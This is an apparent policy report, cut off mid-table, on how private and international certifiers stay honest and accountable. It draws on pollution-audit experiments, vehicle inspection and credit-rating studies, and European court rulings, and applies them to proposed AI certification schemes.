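The usual defence of private expert bodies draws on political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between two sources of legitimacy: people can take part in an institution's decisions, or the decisions can solve people's problems. Few voters want to decide technical questions such as how to account for hedges. They may reasonably accept an expert board's choice if the board's power is narrow, it consults openly and explains its decisions, and someone independent can correct it when it breaks its own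 rules. ICANN's bylaws contain most of these safeguards. For policies that would substantially affect the internet or outsiders, they require at least 21 days' public notice and a chance to comment. They also require ICANN's board to publish reasons for its decisions.

This defence depends on the body following its procedure even when a powerful party wants it to hurry, which the IASB failed to do in 2008. An open procedure can also favour those with the money to use it. The Amazon countries had diplomats and a seat on the advisory committee, and the company Amazon had lawyers who could spend years on a single application. People living along the river had none of these and relied on their governments to speak for them.

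Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares ICANN with three other international organisations and concludes that legitimacy, flexibility and enforceability often trade off against one another. Four organisations are too few to establish a general rule, but the IASB's experience is consistent with Bayer's conclusion. The IASB acted fastest when it gave up the consultation that gave it much of its legitimacy.

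The defence is also weaker when a technical decision requires a choice between conflicting values. ICANN's experts could establish who had a legal right to "Amazon", but not how much a region's heritage should count against a company's brand. The IASB could explain which accounts would be more accurate in a crisis, but it was a political choice whether to accept less accuracy for the sake of calmer markets. An AI certifier would face the same difficulty if it both set the limit on acceptable risk and tested models against it.

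## Experiments and statistics: do certifiers report honestly on those who pay them

Shipowners, forest companies and AI developers usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so a strict certifier may lose business. Researchers have measured how this arrangement affects factory inspectors, car inspectors and bond raters. Their studies do not cover AI, but they test the same financial relationship.

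### When leniency pays

A certifier profits from issuing an undeserved certificate when *g* > *q* × *L*, where *g* is what it gains by being lenient, *q* is the chance of exposure, and *L* is the income it would lose if exposed.

Suppose a developer's model ought to fail. If the certifier fails it, the developer may go elsewhere, which costs the certifier an expected $3 million in future fees. The certifier could also save $1 million by skipping some tests, so leniency is worth $4 million. The false certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the certifier $40 million in lost business. The expected loss is only $2 million, so leniency pays. It would stop paying if the chance of discovery rose above 10 per cent (*g* divided by *L*). The table varies the arrangement, and all the figures are invented.

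| Arrangement | *g* ($m) | *q* | *L* ($m) | *q* × *L* ($m) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 4 | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | Leniency |
| Fixed fee, but developer still chooses | 4 | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | Leniency |
| Fixed fee and random assignment | 1 | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | Honesty |
| The same, with a $2m bribe | 3 | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | Leniency |
| Developer chooses, one certificate in five re-checked | 4 | 24% | 40 | 9.6 | Honesty |
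| The same, but exposure costs little | 4 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 | Leniency |

A fixed fee stops the developer from paying more for a pass, but the developer can still hire another certifier next year. If an outside authority assigns certifiers at random, a certifier no longer loses a client by failing it, and its only remaining gain from a false pass is the money saved on tests. Re-checking one certificate in five raises the chance of exposure from 5 to 24 per cent (5 per cent, plus a fifth of the remaining 95), assuming that a re-check always finds the fault. But re-checking only works if someone then punishes the certifier.

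The inequality assumes that certifiers weigh what they stand to gain and lose. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing how auditors are paid might achieve little. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether such a change would make a difference.

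### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the required samples.

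Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to new audit rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the existing system as a control group.

| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a price they agreed | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
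| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked some control plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

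Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but in the re-checks 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention. Only 19 per cent of the re-checks fell in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. This result also suggests that changing the incentives overcomes auditors' loyalty to their clients, conscious or not.

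Plants under the new rules also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the control group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, although the researchers had other evidence that the high readings were genuine.

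The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants probably responded most because more honest reports exposed them to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where a plant was only slightly over.

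### Which of the changes worked

The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because every treated plant received all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. A government that copied only the random assignment could not assume that false reports would also fall by 80 per cent.

The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not monitored can keep the extra money and still skip the tests. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the work. Re-checks give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if plants still hire their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

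Duflo and colleagues do have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so crediting it with the jump assumes that nothing else changed for treated plants then. They also found tentative signs that re-checks made auditors more careful. When re-checks began at control plants, auditors who had recently been re-checked at one reported more accurately at others.

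Gujarat extended parts of the scheme to the whole state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, describes software that assigns auditors at random so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the match. Plants pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The permanent scheme may not work as well as the trial, which lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

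### Competition for lenient customers

Vehicle inspections create a similar problem, because drivers want to pass and other people breathe most of the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that such misconduct is especially likely when stations cannot compete on price. Fixed fees could therefore do harm by themselves, since certifiers that cannot lower their prices may offer an easier test.

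The effect in New York was tiny, however. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds that an additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate, which was 93 per cent, by less than 0.1 percentage points. It also cites a 1998 study of California by Thomas Hubbard, in which a competitor in the same small postal area raised the rate from 78.4 to 80.2 per cent.

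Barahona and colleagues think these studies came too late, when most stations were already competing and many were already lenient. Their working paper uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where about half of the local markets had a single operator. Between 2013 and 2024 the government brought new operators into 13 markets. Comparing the same vehicles and stations before and after, they estimate that a new competitor raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests alone rose by about 5 points from 90 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

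The increase was largest where a monopoly had ended, and further competitors added little. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for easy tests while customers still had no alternative. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several operators, they too found almost no effect, which supports their explanation of the American results.

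They also report that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in places where a competitor arrived. That figure is less convincing, because the government mainly added operators where the number of vehicles had grown, and the extra traffic could also have raised pollution. They found no effect on road accidents.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to one operator, chosen by competitive tender. No rival could then take the operator's customers by offering easier tests, and companies would still compete for the contract. If a monopoly is politically impossible, the government could assign drivers to stations and make them pay to switch. An international AI certifier with a monopoly would have no reason to attract developers with easy tests. But states would need a way to replace a bad certifier, and no single government could run the tender.

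Independent measurements are not always available, but falsified results can leave a pattern in the data. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of vehicles with a given emissions reading dropped abruptly at the legal limit, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If certifiers published numerical scores against a fixed threshold, an AI regulator could look for scores clustered just on the passing side, though developers might also produce such a cluster honestly by doing just enough work to pass.

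### Who pays, and who comes back

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings as Fitch grew. Their ratings also became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. Companies becoming safer could explain the higher ratings, but would not necessarily explain why the ratings became less informative.

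Still, Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore disputed.

Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same companies avoids part of this problem. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business at stake.

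Brands that buy from foreign factories also hire private auditors, who check working conditions against the brand's code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, so this result does not prove that auditors hid violations, but it is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat.

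Teams also reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the same factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time, and may come to see things as the managers do. But more experienced and better trained teams reported more violations. An AI certifier could therefore try keeping its experts for many years while moving them between developers.

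That would be expensive if every new team needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because they have to learn a client's books.

Auditors may also hope to sell a client other services. In Gujarat, 44 per cent of control plants hired an environmental consultant in 2010, paying about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. Audit firms could compete for that work. Short and colleagues cite research in which private inspectors were more lenient when they had lucrative services to sell. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers address this temptation by banning consulting.

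### Can reputation keep certifiers honest?

Certifiers often reply that their business depends on trust, so lying would put it at risk. In the inequality, a valuable reputation increases *L*. Some evidence from the Gujarat experiment supports them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but the best were roughly accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th. With so few firms, this difference could easily be due to chance.

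The more accurate auditors' clients also faced fewer costly penalties. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of auditor accuracy was associated with a 22 per cent reduction. The relationship was no weaker after controlling for how much pollution the regulator had previously found at the plant. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to show the regulator that they would comply.

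A market for honest audits can therefore survive among dishonest ones, but only if someone can tell them apart. The head of Gujarat's regulator said his staff knew which auditors were good, but many buyers of AI systems lack this knowledge. The honest firms also failed to improve the system as a whole, because plants with something to hide could still hire the dishonest ones. A good reputation can also cause problems if a regulator stops looking closely at a trusted auditor's clients.

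Reputation may do more to keep certifiers honest when there are few of them, because each has more to lose and outsiders can follow its record more easily. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in their main paper, but add that even very concentrated American markets have recently failed to produce reliable reports without a regulator. The Chilean results also suggest that a single operator can be more honest than several, though perhaps only because it doesn't lose customers by being strict.

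### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence applies most directly to certificates for AI management. These have many potential clients and several competing certifiers, so governments could assign auditors and compare their results much as Gujarat did. Unannounced re-checks would also be useful, because certifiers know when an accreditor is watching an audit. The auditors in Gujarat could not tell which of their readings someone would check afterwards.

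The conflict of interest would be at least as strong for frontier models. A certifier with four clients could lose a quarter of its income by refusing to certify one of them, so proposals that let developers choose their own verifier are especially risky. Random assignment would protect the certifier from losing the client, but with only a few certifiers and developers, the same people would soon work together again.

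The threat of exposure deters certifiers less when disasters are rare. If only a serious accident could reveal a false certificate, and the chance of one were 1 per cent, the certifier in the first example would have to lose more than $400 million to outweigh its $4 million gain. A firm worth $40 million cannot lose that much. The accident might also happen years later, after the responsible managers had left. States would therefore have to make exposure more likely instead of relying on larger penalties.

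Re-checks could do this, but they would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineering colleges could take another sample and compare it with a limit in milligrams. AI would be easier to re-check in one respect, because a regulator could keep a copy of the certified model and repeat the certifier's tests on the same version, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. This would catch a certifier that skipped tests or altered the results, but it would not reveal that a test was a poor measure of danger, because the second evaluator would be using the same test.

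A bonus for accuracy would have the same weakness. The Gujarat formula rewarded auditors for matching a physical measurement. Without an equivalent measurement for AI safety, a regulator could only reward certifiers for agreeing with another evaluator. Certifiers might then learn to predict that evaluator's opinion instead of looking for unfamiliar risks.

A different check may suit AI better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have experts build a known flaw into a test model and send it to certifiers along with ordinary ones. The regulator would then learn, without waiting for an accident, which certifiers missed or concealed the flaw. Passing this test would show only that a certifier could find the kinds of flaw the experts had thought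 to plant.

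## Court judgments: who can sue or overrule a private certifier

A certifier risks more by issuing a false certificate if the people harmed can sue it. Courts can also overturn an unfair refusal or strike down a certifier's rules. But judges first have to decide whether a certifier is an ordinary business or holds public power, and their answers vary. The best-known judgments are mostly European, and none concerns AI.

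### Must a private certifier obey public law?

Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer of copper fittings for water pipes, sold its products mainly in Germany. In late 1999 it applied for a certificate from DVGW, a private non-profit association that writes standards for the German water industry and certifies products against them. DVGW issued the certificate, but later required fittings to survive 3,000 hours, about four months, in boiling water. In June 2005 it withdrew Fra.bo's certificate because the company had not supplied a report showing that its fittings had passed the test. Plaia (2014), in *Da Düsseldorf a Lussemburgo e ritorno*, observes that the new test was meant to make pipes last longer and had nothing to do with the safety of drinking water.

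EU law forbids member states to put up unjustified barriers to one another's goods. In July 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule also bound DVGW, a private association that the German state neither funded nor controlled. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) sets out the court's three reasons. German law presumed that products with DVGW's certificate complied with national requirements. The alternative, a report from an independent expert, was too costly and complicated to be much use. Almost all German customers bought certified fittings. DVGW therefore "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market".

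The Court did not explain what could justify such a restriction. The case went back to the appeal court in Düsseldorf, which held in August 2013 that DVGW had withdrawn the certificate unlawfully and owed damages. By then Fra.bo had been out of its main market for most of a decade.

The judgment may not apply to every private certifier. Schepel (2013), in *The New Approach to the New Approach*, reads it as mainly about the German regulation, which encouraged companies to obtain the certificate. On that reading, a certificate that no law mentions could fall outside the rule even if every customer insists on it. Schepel also worries that the rule could apply too broadly. If it also covers Europe-wide standards, any manufacturer that dislikes one could challenge it in any court in the Union, and standard-setting could stop.

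An EU government that gives legal weight to a private AI certificate would therefore also make the certifier easier to sue. But only companies that want to sell something can use this rule. It protects them from a certifier that is too strict, but does nothing for a member of the public who thinks a certificate was too easy to get. If anything, the risk of being sued for refusing a certificate gives a certifier a reason to pass doubtful cases.

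American competition law can have a similar effect. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v Hydrolevel* (1982), a case again brought by a manufacturer, the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers on its boiler committee, one of whom worked for a competitor, gave a misleading interpretation of its safety code.

### Can the victims of a shipwreck sue?

The tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. According to the CML-CMI Database, a collection of maritime case law, the ship was built in 1975 and had an owner in Malta, a commercial manager in the Bahamas and a separate company in charge of maintenance. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the owner, the technical manager and the oil company Total. The Cour de cassation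 (2012), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld the convictions that September. Although the ship sank outside French territorial waters, the court held that France had jurisdiction because the accident happened in its exclusive economic zone, according to a summary published by the United Nations Environment Programme.

Less than a month earlier, in August 2012, a US federal appeals court had ruled for the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which Spain had sued in New York. ABS had classed the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker that sank off Spain in 2002. The court found that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. It did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty at all. The result may have differed from that in the *Erika* case partly because of who collected the evidence. In France, an investigating judge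 began collecting it three days after the sinking, whereas Spain had to build its own civil case against a foreign company.

English law has also favoured classification societies. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a society's surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank about a week later with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. The Lords were concerned, among other things, that societies, which work for the collective welfare, might become more defensive if cargo owners could sue them.

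A classification society that issues certificates for a flag state might claim that state's immunity from foreign courts. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) tried this when France sued it over the oil tanker *Prestige*. France argued that issuing class certificates did not make an American company part of the Bahamian state, and the Cour d'appel de Bordeaux (2017) refused ABS immunity.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same immunity defence after the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it is based. RINA argued that it had certified the ferry on behalf of Panama, the flag state, but IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) points out that the shipowner had chosen and paid RINA. According to the court's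 press release on *LG and Others v Rina SpA and Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (2020), it held that the victims could sue in Italy and that RINA could claim immunity only for work that exercised Panama's public powers.

That judgment came more than fourteen years after the sinking. It settled only where the victims could sue and did not decide whether RINA had been careless. A government that authorises an AI certifier could avoid much of this delay by first requiring the certifier to give up any claim to immunity.

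### Can patients sue the body that certified a factory?

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Around 2000, its managers began filling some of them with a cheap industrial gel and falsified invoices to hide it. EU law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system, and PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit beforehand, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records.

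When the authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company went bankrupt the same year, so victims looked for others to sue, including its insurer, doctors, clinics, the public health agency and TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. A district court rejected the claim in 2013, partly because she could not prove that her own implants contained the industrial gel. An appeal court also rejected it, holding that TÜV owed patients no duty of care because its checks existed to let the manufacturer sell its products.

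In 2017 the EU Court disagreed, holding that the checks were also meant to protect patients. But it found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's records. They had to act with due diligence, and take further steps if they came across evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether a patient could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body.

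French courts also disagreed with one another for ten years.

| Date | French court | Result for TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable |
| 2018 | Court of Cassation | Quashes an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Partly liable; many claims rejected |
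| May 2023 | Court of Cassation | Liability confirmed; some findings quashed |

The Toulon court had found TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The later rulings depended more on what TÜV could have noticed. PIP had only one authorised gel supplier. According to a 2021 court statement on justice.fr, the court in Aix-en-Provence reasoned that a proper check would have shown, over several years, that PIP was buying far too little of this gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV would then have had to investigate, and unannounced visits would have exposed the fraud.

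The Cour de cassation (2023) agreed that the purchases were a warning sign, because they were too small for PIP's production and there were none in 2004. PIP had not hidden these figures, which were in accounts the auditors could consult. But in another ruling on the same day, the court partly overturned a judgment that blamed TÜV for PIP's certification from April 2001 onwards. The fraud had begun only in late 2002, and the lower court had found that TÜV should have noticed the problem at an audit in November 2004. A woman who received her implants before TÜV could have noticed the problem has a much weaker claim against it.

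TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses how much the appeal courts had differed. After the Paris ruling, TÜV's lawyer argued that it contradicted the EU Court's 2017 judgment. That argument is doubtful, because the EU Court had required a notified body to respond to warning signs, and the French courts found that there had been such a sign.

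By making certifiers liable for overlooking evidence in front of them, these rulings could lead AI certifiers to prefer contracts that give them little to look at. The French decisions limit this incentive by also counting records that the auditors could have consulted. A law that specifies what a certifier must examine, such as a developer's incident reports and unpublished test results, would be safer. The EU did something similar for medical devices when it replaced its directive with a regulation that requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

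### Can courts review private rule-makers and their tribunals?

Private bodies often also send disputes to a private tribunal. In international sport this is usually the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. Athletes must accept its jurisdiction to compete, and normally only the Swiss Federal Supreme Court can set its decisions aside, on narrow grounds. Three recent judgments have given other courts more influence.

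The International Skating Union (ISU) governs competitive skating and also organises and markets its own events. Other organisers needed its approval, and skaters who took part in unapproved events risked severe penalties. The ISU said it had refused only one application, for a Dubai event that combined speed skating with betting, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024). In December 2023 the EU Court nevertheless found the rules unlawful because their object was to restrict competition, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023). That finding made it unnecessary to prove how much harm the rules had done in practice.

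The International Skating Union (ISU) also required skaters to take their disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. According to the law firm Houthoff (2024), the EU Court of Justice found that this requirement worsened the infringement by making it harder for courts to check the ISU's decisions against EU competition law. Duval (2024) considers this finding one of the least noticed and potentially most important in the Court's sports judgments of that day.

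A body may require prior approval for a good reason, such as making every organiser follow the same safety rules. The International Skating Union's (ISU) approval power was a problem because it was wide and applied to the ISU's own competitors. An AI certifier would be in a similar position if it sold its own models or testing software, or if leading developers controlled it and it could keep newcomers out of the market.

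The second case concerned a Belgian football club, RFC Seraing, which made financing agreements with a Maltese company in 2015. FIFA banned clubs from giving investors a stake in players' future transfer fees, and punished Seraing for doing so. Sportlegis (2025) reports that CAS examined whether FIFA's rules complied with EU law and confirmed part of the penalty, and that the Swiss court upheld the result. Seraing also sued in Belgium, whose highest court asked the EU Court how far Belgian judges could review a decision already final in Switzerland.

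On 1 August 2025, the EU Court ruled that a member state may not treat a Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) award as final in a dispute linked to economic activity in the EU unless one of its courts has been able to review the award effectively against EU public policy, as EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025) explains. Judges must be able to carry out this review on their own initiative, and they must ignore any national law or sports rule that prevents it.

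EU public policy covers only the most fundamental rules. According to Mondaq, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, had wanted national courts to review awards against all EU law, but the Court did not go that far. Even so, Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that courts can now interfere with awards outside the usual procedures for annulling or enforcing them. The concern is reasonable, because if courts in several countries can each reopen a certifier's decision, a developer could hold a certificate that is valid in one country and disputed in another.

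In the third case, the South African runner Caster Semenya challenged the rules of World Athletics, the sport's governing body, in 2018. The rules required some women with naturally high testosterone to lower it before competing in certain events. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss court rejected her appeal in 2020. Semenya then went to the European Court of Human Rights. She had to bring the case against Switzerland because World Athletics is not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025).

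On 10 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had denied Semenya a fair hearing. Because she had been forced to use the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and only Swiss judges could review its decision, they had to review it with particular rigour, but they interpreted public policy too narrowly, according to PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025). A press release from the court records that its judges voted 13 to 4 not to consider her complaints about discrimination and private life, because she was not within Switzerland's jurisdiction for those complaints. Semenya won after seven years, but the court did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful.

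Both judgments depend on the fact that athletes must accept arbitration to compete. A company that freely agrees to arbitration has less reason to complain about its limits. AI developers would be in the athletes' position if a government or a large market accepted only one certifier. The judgments also do little for states outside Europe. South Africa, for example, cannot use the *Seraing* rule to give its own courts' rulings on FIFA effect in other countries. States that set up an international AI certifier could address this by agreeing in its statutes which courts may review its decisions, and by letting people sue where the harm occurred.

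### Must standards with legal effect be open to read?

Standards bodies usually hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies. This is a problem when a standard has legal effect, because people may have to pay to find out what the law requires of them.

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four standards on toys and chemicals. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, had written them, and products that met them were presumed to comply with EU law. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and it saw no overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission.

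The Court of Justice overturned this in March 2024. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court held that the standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the rule of law and the principle of openness required the Commission to disclose them. The judgment did not abolish the copyright, as Danish Standards emphasised in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). The case was about access to documents held by a public institution, and someone who obtains a standard this way does not necessarily gain the right to republish it.

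Public.Resource.Org had more success on that point in the United States, where a federal appeals court in Washington allowed it in 2023 to post, for non-commercial purposes, private standards that the government had made part of the law.

The European judgment should help people read the new AI standard from CEN-CENELEC once the Commission formally recognises it. It would not help with a purely voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, even if most large customers required the certificate. AI tests are also difficult to publish in full, because developers could train a model to pass any test whose questions they had seen. A certifier could publish the requirements, the methods and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders could not then judge whether the questions were any good, so a regulator or court would need confidential access to them.

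### What compensation cannot repair

The threat of damages can make a certifier more careful, and a trial may reveal facts that the certifier would not have published. But compensation is a poor substitute for the kind of supervision the EU applies to classification societies, because it comes only after someone has been hurt, often long after.

Schmitt had difficulty proving what was in her implants, and proof would be harder still with AI. Suppose that a criminal uses a certified model to help plan an attack. A victim would have to show that the model made a real difference, that a competent certifier would have found the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. Even if each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be only 34 per cent, and a claimant who had to prove the case on the balance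 of probabilities would lose. A law could help claimants by requiring the certifier to keep its test records, and by presuming that it was at fault if they were missing.

Claimants turned to TÜV because PIP was bankrupt, but a certifier can run out of money too. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that one lawyer represented 20,000 of the women. If each claimed as much as Schmitt did, the total would be €800 million. Certifiers' fees are far smaller than such claims. In *Sundance Cruises v American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a shipowner sought $264 million over a ship that ABS had certified for $85,000. The owner lost, and an American appeals court considered the difference between the fee and the claim strong evidence that the parties had never intended ABS to carry such a risk.

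Victims of the largest disasters would also go mostly unpaid, because a certifier cannot pay more than it has. A certifier with $50 million in assets and insurance could cover only 1% of a $5 billion loss. Governments could require more insurance, and insurers might insist on better testing before selling a policy. But insurers have no long record of AI accidents to base prices on, and they may refuse to cover the worst ones. A safe harbour for certified developers would add to the problem if it protected the developer, the company with the most money, and left victims to sue the certifier.

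## Proposed designs for a private or international AI certifier

Courts decided who was responsible for a bad certificate only after ships had sunk and patients had received defective implants. People who design AI certifiers can settle more of this in advance. Their proposals differ mainly in who sets the goal, who certifies, who pays, who can remove the certifier and how its decisions take effect abroad.

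### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private bodies. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

The government first sets an outcome. For self-driving cars this could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private bodies then develop their own rules and tests, and apply for a licence by showing that these achieve the outcome. Every company in the field must sign a contract with a licensed body and pay that body's fees, but the company can choose the body and switch later. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence.

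Hadfield and Clark call these bodies private regulators because they write the detailed requirements as well as checking compliance. Governments could also authorise them to collect fines. The market is mainly meant to attract investment in better ways of testing AI. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), suggested that OpenAI's own safety team could become such a business.

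Under one proposal, the government would license companies to red-team frontier models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously. It would announce when it expected to issue the licenses and set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed company. Experts would judge applicants against the general principle that their testing should justify high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and add more specific requirements as they learned.

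The model is also hardest to apply here, because biological attacks are too rare for a government to compare certifiers by their results. The experts would have to judge the certifiers' methods instead. The government would then need many of the specialists whose scarcity was a reason for turning to private bodies.

A numerical target doesn't necessarily solve this. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones. A developer knows exactly what it has to achieve. But if each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

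Clark and Hadfield also expected governments to save effort by overseeing perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. That saving mostly disappears for frontier models, since a government might have to oversee as many certifiers as there are developers.

### One certifier for several countries

Hadfield and Clark think regulatory markets could work globally without governments agreeing on common rules. Each government would license the private regulators that met its own goals, and a regulator could hold licences in many countries. They illustrate this with seven imaginary regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people.

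| Private regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
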